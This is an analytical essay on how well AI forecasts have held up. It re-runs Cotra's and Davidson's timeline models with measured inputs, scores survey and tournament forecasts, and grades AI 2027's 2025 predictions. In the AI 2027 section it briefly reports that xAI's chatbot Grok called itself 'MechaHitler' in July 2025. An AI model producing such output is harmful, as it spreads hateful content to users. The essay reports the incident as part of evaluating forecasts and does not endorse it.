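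Cotra lengthened this to 2 to 3 years because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She acknowledged that some readers would adjust in the other direction, and Astral Codex Ten explains why those readers would have been closer. Efficiency improves slowly on an easy, old target, where researchers have already found the simple gains, and much faster at the frontier. Estimates can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task.

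Using the 16-month figure unchanged, with Alexander's other inputs, would have cut the time for twelve orders of magnitude from 21.6 years to 18, still well above the 11.7 years that the measured rates give. Cotra had only one suitable study, and the rate it suggested was too slow. A wide range for this input would have helped more than a better single value.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made this criticism about two years after the report. He thought the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single values, and he correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed. The blogger nostalgebraist similarly complained that Cotra's report looked elaborate but depended on one or two numbers, chiefly the continued fall in the price of compute, and that she had spent her time on the wrong ones.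 The blogger also cited her admission about algorithmic progress as a reason for doubt. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about compute prices but right about the general problem.

The documentation let Crox and Alexander find the error and estimate its size, and it let critics suspect the right input years earlier. But a reader in 2020 would have had trouble using the warning to improve the forecast date. Cotra named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty, and she believed the model overstated the chance of very early arrival because of obstacles such as regulation. A reader who followed her advice on that point would have moved the date later.

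Faster growth also makes the choice of horizon matter less. The central requirements for the short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 12.6 years to close at 2.5-fold annual growth but only 4.9 years at 10.7-fold. Varying both inputs together would have shown this. Readers could have done so with the adjustable model Cotra provided, but according to one commenter at Astral Codex Ten, people treated the median "as gospel".

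Forecasters were also slow to add the correction to their models. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, mainly because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI to automating AI research. A reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested every year. By December 2022 Epoch AI had estimated a doubling time of nine months. Yet Davidson's default settings, published in 2023, imply just over three years, even though Epoch AI staff wrote his code.

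Another commenter doubted that a better input would have changed what Cotra published, because if the model had given a startlingly early date, she might have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom on algorithmic progress because there was only one study to use, and that most of her other inputs held up. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision had shortened the forecast without directly changing the algorithmic progress input, so she had other ways to move the date. A re-run can show what date the model would have produced, but it can't test whether Cotra would have accepted it.

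### The same model with superforecasters' inputs

New inputs improve a forecast only if they are better than the old ones. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) put superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model and kept her compute requirements. The median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090.

The largest cause was spending. The superforecasters' answers implied that the cost of the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in the version of Cotra's model that Hadshar used. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more by mid-2023. Their forecast and Cotra's for the price of compute were also wrong by then, though Cotra's was closer. The superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress, a halving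 time of 1.6 years, was better than Cotra's, but their forecast of slow spending growth outweighed this advantage.

The exercise also separated disagreement about inputs from disagreement about the model. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model yields about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. As Hadshar cautions, they would probably have rejected the model's assumptions, so better data on chip prices would be unlikely to bring them into agreement with Cotra.

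### What moved Davidson's date

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's write-up shows that the measured growth rates account for only about half of the change. The other half comes from a much lower compute requirement:

| Growth rates | Compute required (FLOP) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | 10^36 | 2040 |
| Measured | 10^36 | late 2034 |
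| Davidson's | 2 × 10^32 | 2032 |
| Measured | 2 × 10^32 | late 2028 |

To get the lower requirement, Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated their effective compute at 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting at 2.5% takes slightly less, so Crox put full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

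The 2.5% figure is Crox's judgement. He supported it with METR's early tests and Epoch AI's interviews with researchers, but said it was hard to ground in data. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and warned that 0.25% or 15% would change the results substantially. His guess may well be better than Davidson's, since he had seen two more years of AI systems. But late 2034 is the date to use for seeing how measurement alone changed the forecast.

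The figure of 2030 isn't a direct output of Davidson's model either, because Crox switched to spreadsheets for his final scenarios. He reduced the growth rates by hand and added AI's help with research only near the end. The scenarios reach full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, which average to about 2030. Comparing that average with Davidson's median of 2043 mixes two statistics, much as the newspapers did with AI 2027.

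Alexander is encouraged that the corrected date matches current opinion. The match is weak support for the model, because current forecasts aren't independent of it. Epoch AI helped build the model and supplied the new inputs. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's framework and used it with his own compute requirement.

### Errors that new inputs can't reveal

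A model can have accurate inputs and still combine them badly. An outside critic who read the code for Davidson's model found an example in the lines that set how much compute each level of automation requires. The user chooses the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between 20% and 100%. The code then calculates the lower levels from the same gap. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute but the 20% level stays where it was. The requirements, in FLOP, change like this:

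| Share of tasks AI can automate | Davidson's best guess | Hardest tasks made 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |

Making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easy ones easier, by a factor of about 12 at the 5% level. AI then reaches 6% automation, when investors notice, about two and a half years sooner. Davidson doesn't argue in his report that the world works this way. He chose the curve partly for convenience and said he expected the real one to look different. When the critic rewrote these lines to fit Davidson's stated views, the predicted date came more than two years earlier. Crox also tried a smoother curve and found little effect on the date of full automation, so the problem may matter more for the early milestones.

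The critic also objected more broadly to treating the model's results as facts about the world. Davidson had concluded that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. That holds in the model if a user changes only one setting, but in reality, whatever slows the takeoff could also delay AGI. For example, if businesses have trouble fitting AI into their work, automation takes longer and investors have less reason to pay for the next AI model. The critic found a set of plausible inputs for which Davidson's conclusion reverses.

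Even a perfect match with past data can leave a model's parameters undetermined. In Davidson's model, the rate of software progress depends on how fast research inputs grow and on the returns to that growth. To reproduce the measured threefold yearly progress, Crox raised input growth from 18% to 140% a year and kept the returns at 1.25, since 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3. He could have fitted the same measurement by keeping growth at 18% and raising the returns to 6.6, since 1.18^6.6 is also about 3. But the two versions give very different forecasts. If AI doubles the research input, software becomes 2.4 times as efficient with returns of 1.25, and nearly 100 times as efficient with returns of 6.6. Crox preferred 1.25 because separate research by Epoch AI supported values near it.

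Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, mainly criticized the compute requirement, which is even harder to check. He didn't believe that anyone could learn the requirement for AGI from brains or evolution, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. He also proposed a backtest, which Alexander discussed in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The test was whether methods from before deep learning could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times the compute. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 50 takes about 14 years. If the old methods would have failed even with that compute, better algorithms do something that extra compute can't replace, and multiplying the two together is only an approximation. Crox acknowledged a version of this problem. The transformer, the design behind current language models, beats older designs at large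 scale but does worse at small scale, so its advantage isn't a fixed multiple.

Alexander defends the requirement by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. Removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that averaging helps only if the method behind the estimates is sound, and that an anchor dominated by nematodes is a reason to distrust the others too. This objection seems right, within limits. The cancellation shows that the date doesn't depend on the strangest anchors, but it isn't evidence that the sensible-looking one is correct.

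The two also disagree about why AI has improved so quickly. Alexander sees no change of method large enough to prove Yudkowsky right on that point, though he credits him with expecting AGI well before 2050. The reply points to test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while working on an answer. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If much of the recent progress came from test-time compute, a re-run that attributes all of it to training compute and algorithms could give a plausible date for the wrong reasons. A commenter on the reply thought the effect was limited, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

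Yudkowsky's own forecast can't be tested the same way because he set out much of his case as a dialogue, without a table of inputs. If AGI arrives around 2030, he will have been closer than Cotra, but there will be no calculation to show which of his reasons were right.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made, and that her report was a way to bound timelines rather than pinpoint a date. He has a point, since training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI. The date when it becomes affordable is therefore a loose upper limit, which an earlier arrival by another route wouldn't contradict. But Cotra also published a median and a 10% date, and people who plan around a median aren't using it as a limit. Karnofsky himself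 said the method influenced his timelines more than anything except trust in other people's views.

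## Scoring AI forecasts from surveys and tournaments

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have reached their target dates. Surveys and tournaments are a good source of these because the organisers ask hundreds of people the same questions and then publish the outcomes.

### Measures of error

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

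Forecasters can't gain by exaggerating. If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the q(1 − q) part, and the rest is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, and Costa wants forecasters to use such rules in backtests. ForecastBench, a question set that Karger, Bastani and colleagues built to test AI forecasting systems, now uses a rescaled version of this rule in which always answering 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. The rescaling doesn't change any rankings, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a post by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.

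The basic check for forecasts given as ranges is coverage, which means that 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before there is an outcome. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking his readers for 90% intervals on how AI would rank in a programming contest. The intervals were so narrow that at most half can contain the result, whatever it is.

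Scoring forecasts only by coverage rewards vague ones, since a range of 0–100% contains every possible benchmark score. An interval score avoids this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For 80% intervals, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. If the outcome is 40.7%, a range of 30–50% scores 20, a range of 0–100% scores 100, and a range of 20–35% scores 15 + 57 = 72.

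Forecasts of quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue, should be scored by the ratio between the forecast and the true value. Forecasts of half and double the true value then count as equally wrong, and a scorer can average the logarithms of the ratios. Any score means little without a simple baseline for comparison, such as assuming no change or extending the recent trend.

Forecasts from surveys and tournaments can be scored properly only if the organisers fix the resolution criteria in advance. *Introducing LEAP*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Elon Musk's statement in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Musk gave no test and no probability, so anyone grading the statement afterwards can choose a test that makes it right or wrong.

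### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, an online publication about AI, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and X, to forecast five benchmark scores and several real-world effects of AI for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far from typical. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last two columns of the table below compare the median forecast with a baseline of no change.

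| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of median | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
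| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | factor of 1.9 | factor of 6.5 |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | factor of 3.2 | factor of 1.4 |

The median forecasts were very accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They were much too low on Cybench and revenue, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they were only slightly better than predicting no change. Predicting no change would have been more accurate than the forecast for public concern about technology. That forecast was off by less than 1.5 percentage points but by a larger factor than the revenue forecast, so which miss was worst depends on how error is measured.

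The outcomes used for scoring also have problems. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and two leading models had not been evaluated on it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. After the analysis came out, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error. The analysis's text still describes the forecast as fairly close.

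Some participants also gave 80% intervals. Across the seven questions, 702 of 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome, which suggests good calibration. But the intervals were not independent tests, because they covered only seven outcomes. Coverage was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and only 58% on revenue, so a different choice of questions could easily have made the same people look underconfident or badly overconfident.

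### Three probabilities

OpenAI's safety framework assigned risk levels to its models in several areas. AI Digest asked for the probability that each level would rise. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three rose, so the Brier score is

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.2575

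This score is slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to show whether the forecasts were good. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% had been exactly the right probabilities and the three events were independent, a forecaster who gave them would score worse than 0.25 about 40% of the time, calculated over the eight possible combinations of outcomes. The same forecasts would have scored 0.124 if the chemical and biological level had stayed where it was and the other two outcomes had been the same.

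A fourth question, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40%. OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, and the question resolved inconclusively. The average score over four questions would have been 0.283 if the persuasion level had risen and 0.233 if it had stayed the same, in which case the forecasters would have beaten the 50% baseline. The questions weren't independent, because the same company set every level, largely for the same models.

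### Written reasons and moving baselines

Epoch AI looked for the causes of the misses in explanations that a few dozen participants gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend, and many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. On chemical and biological threats, a model could meet OpenAI's criteria for a higher level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping a person with basic training create a known one. Many forecasters reasonably argued that new threats would be hard to develop, but they underestimated how much models could help novices. The probabilities alone couldn't have shown which part of the question they got wrong.

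The revenue forecasts were harder to diagnose. Participants might have confused annualised revenue, the current rate scaled up to a full year, with total revenue for 2025. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the annualised figure and two the full-year total, while 22 were too vague to classify. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that confusion wasn't the main problem.

An old baseline contributed to the error in the median forecast. The $4.7 billion that AI Digest supplied included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the combined figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied figure. Applying the same factor to $6.4 billion gives $22 billion, which would remove about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. However, participants who knew the figure was old may already have allowed for this. Many wrote that they expected revenue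 to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion, whereas actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold from that baseline.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks later, and some participants still used the older SWE-bench score. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the outcome, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median was nearly perfect, but it combined two groups that had erred in opposite directions. The starting and final scores also came from different evaluators. OpenAI reported the 24%, but Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. To separate forecasters' skill from the information they had, an analyst needs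 the date of each forecast and the figures the forecaster saw.

Sound arguments sometimes led to inaccurate forecasts. Participants who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that companies were working hard on it and that reasoning models suited its tasks. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly right and couldn't fully explain why scores had stopped rising near 80%.

### The 2022 tournament

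The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, partly to see whether they could persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, includes the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came true:

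| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, yet the two were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts also expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in other fields, where this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters'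 was 0.32 million, against an actual 0.01 million. The overall comparison therefore depended on how many questions were about AI, which favoured the experts, and how many were about climate, which favoured the superforecasters.

Question selection also affects how hard a simple baseline is to beat. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events, which didn't happen. In the AI Digest survey, by contrast, no change was a poor forecast for most of the benchmarks. In the institute's study, the group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

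### The continuing expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is designed to build a longer record by surveying the same people in monthly waves from June 2025 until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Members explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

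Since the same people answer repeatedly, a shift in the results can't come from a new sample. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, for example, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel's June 2026 update shows how quickly near-term forecasts can go out of date. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, most of the way from the baseline to the experts' median.

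The same update gives a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, which is easy to misread because it assumes that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts' median probability for that was 80%. Assuming it happens, their median date was 2050 and their 75% point was 2065. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is closer to 2057. This is approximate, because each median may come from a different expert. The definition of AGI also varies slightly. The survey question required AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, while a footnote in the institute's post refers to top human performance.

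### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups, including his own, with what happened over about 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by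 July.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, so his Brier score on that question would be 0.86 if the solution holds. The median expert on the institute's panel had given a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

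Todd attributes forecasting progress that was too slow to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated benchmark gains as additive, but on the curve that scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

His scoring in October catches underestimates first, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. This bias can't explain misses as large as those on the two benchmarks, although the FrontierMath gap is probably smaller than it looks. The 94% presumably comes from the corrected version of the benchmark. The original had a ceiling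 of 57%, and rescaling Todd's 32% to account for that gives 56%, which is still far too low.

Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever company leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months. This verdict is harder to check because many of the leaders' statements, like Musk's, had no resolution criteria, and Todd had to decide what each statement meant before he could judge it.

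### Questions that overlap

Assessments of how well experts forecast AI progress over the same period can differ depending on which questions are scored. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared events with the 32 milestones in a 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, looked at forecasts about language models and concluded that progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both conclusions can be true because the survey's milestones included physical tasks such as folding laundry as well as language tasks such as writing school essays.

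Adding questions helps less when their outcomes move together. A stronger model tends to raise scores on every benchmark at once, and Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath and OSWorld results correlate strongly with those on the coding tests. If each pair of n questions has errors with correlation r, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 amount to about 1.2. Forecasters who were right about five benchmarks in one year may have made one good guess about the pace of AI.

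### Question wording

Changing the question can move a forecast by more than a lifetime. In their surveys of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues ask some participants when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They ask others when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% probability. Its figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Sarma and colleagues, the survey organisers at AI Impacts and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

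| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In four surveys, researchers have predicted a later date for the full automation of all occupations than for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later. The researchers who ran the surveys don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats both questions as about what is feasible. Readers need the exact wording of the questions to settle such a disagreement.

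The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half of the participants in the 2023 survey gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get the year 2047. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects within one definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' analysis recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much closer to what the researchers answered than the single year 2047.

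Wording also caused an error that readers found in the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its panel. The institute had reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. But it had asked them what percentage of panel members would choose that scenario as the best match for reality, as an appendix to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) shows. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, despite knowing that it would not be the most popular of the three options.

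### From short range to long range

People who predict next year's benchmarks well don't necessarily have better views about AGI. In short-range geopolitical tournaments, forecasters who have been accurate tend to stay accurate, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found over two seasons. But in the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39).

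People can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, largely because he considers benchmarks a weak guide to it. He and Lifland could both forecast every score correctly and be no closer to agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to long-range existential risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcome will favour one group, but it will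 depend on one person's judgement and add only one data point.

### Forecasts with and without written reasons

These datasets could help test whether writing down reasons makes forecasts more accurate, but neither Epoch AI's analysis nor the institute's summaries compare forecasts that had written reasons with those that didn't. The AI Digest data are the best suited to this comparison because explanations were optional. Epoch AI noticed that participants who forecast less than 0.9 on RE-Bench, well below the outcome, tended to give little explanation, and one called the number a naive guess. But this observation covers only people whose forecasts were wrong, so it leaves out anyone who made an accurate forecast without explaining it.

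The effect of writing an explanation would be hard to isolate even with a full comparison, because people who volunteer one have probably spent more time on the question and may know more about AI. The institute's panel can't solve this problem if nearly everyone on it has to explain their answers. A fair test would randomly assign people to forecast with or without written reasons, then score both groups on the same questions.

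## Grading scenarios and yearly predictions

The scoring rules for surveys and tournaments need a probability and a clear outcome, and scenarios often have neither. AI 2027 gives no odds for most of its steps, and some of its wording, such as "struggle to get widespread usage", can be interpreted in different ways. The steps also depend on each other. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, all ten come true 11% of the time if they are independent, and up to 80% of the time if they tend to happen together. The grader, who is often also the author, therefore has to decide how much credit to give for coming close, because there is no standard formula.

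### The pace multiplier

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a "pace of progress" for each of their scenario's numerical predictions, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June, two to three months later, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. This implies a pace of between a third and a half, and Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated 44%.

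OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that scores on the SWE-bench Verified coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one.

The graders' headline result was that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category first gives 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the compute predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged 53% to produce that mean.

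AI Futures Project prefers the categories because its main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of compute, and it can track capabilities directly. That is a good reason, and the choice gave the group the less flattering headline result. But the group doesn't seem to have fixed the weights before seeing the results.

The weights matter because Lifland and Kokotajlo turned the pace into dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or from month 21 to month 33 after publication. At pace p, an event due in month m arrives in month m/p:

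| Pace | Source of the figure | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | about January 2030 |
| 65% | Headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 results therefore give dates for automated coding that are 11 months apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved their headline range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

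Time horizons got two grades. They grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on AI 2027's public graph, which its authors had drawn incorrectly, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging the model, but 0.66 seems a fairer grade for the prediction, because the graph is what readers saw in April 2025. The graders also chose the central run afterwards, from the simulations in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027.

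The lowest grade, about 17%, went to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. The estimate of uplift at the scenario's start had since been lowered. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and researchers later conclude that it rose from 1.05 to 1.2. Uplift made three-quarters of the predicted gain but only just reached the level where the scenario began. AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade too harsh. One blogger took the 17% to mean that uplift was 17% of the predicted level, and corrected the post after Lifland and Kokotajlo explained the grade.

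### Verdicts in words

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, sometimes generously. AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The graders didn't think many people used agents that way, but considered the spirit of the prediction correct because agents had become more autonomous. They were stricter elsewhere, admitting that one accurate passage had already been true at publication and that the leading American companies were 0–2 months apart instead of the predicted 3–9.

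AI 2027 also predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would no longer happen in ordinary use unless users provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed. Lifland and Kokotajlo left it unclear whether this counted against the prediction. A reader raised a similar problem with the prediction that companies would update models "frequently". The reader had taken this to mean daily or weekly retraining, and would have given the prediction a B or B-minus.

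### Grading the same scenario again

By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Some of the rise came from new data, but the graders had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions, and they split uplift into two measures. Dropping the benchmarks probably raised the grade and dropping compute may have lowered it, so the change since February doesn't reliably show whether AI progress sped up.

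Their largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed more prominent to them, so they wondered whether a different measure would have been better. They may be right, but an author who can replace a measure after a miss has a lot of freedom in grading the forecast.

They also marked the mid-2026 chapter as more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a priority, which hadn't happened as far as they knew. The pace multiplier can't capture this kind of error because it assumes that events follow the scenario's path at a different speed.

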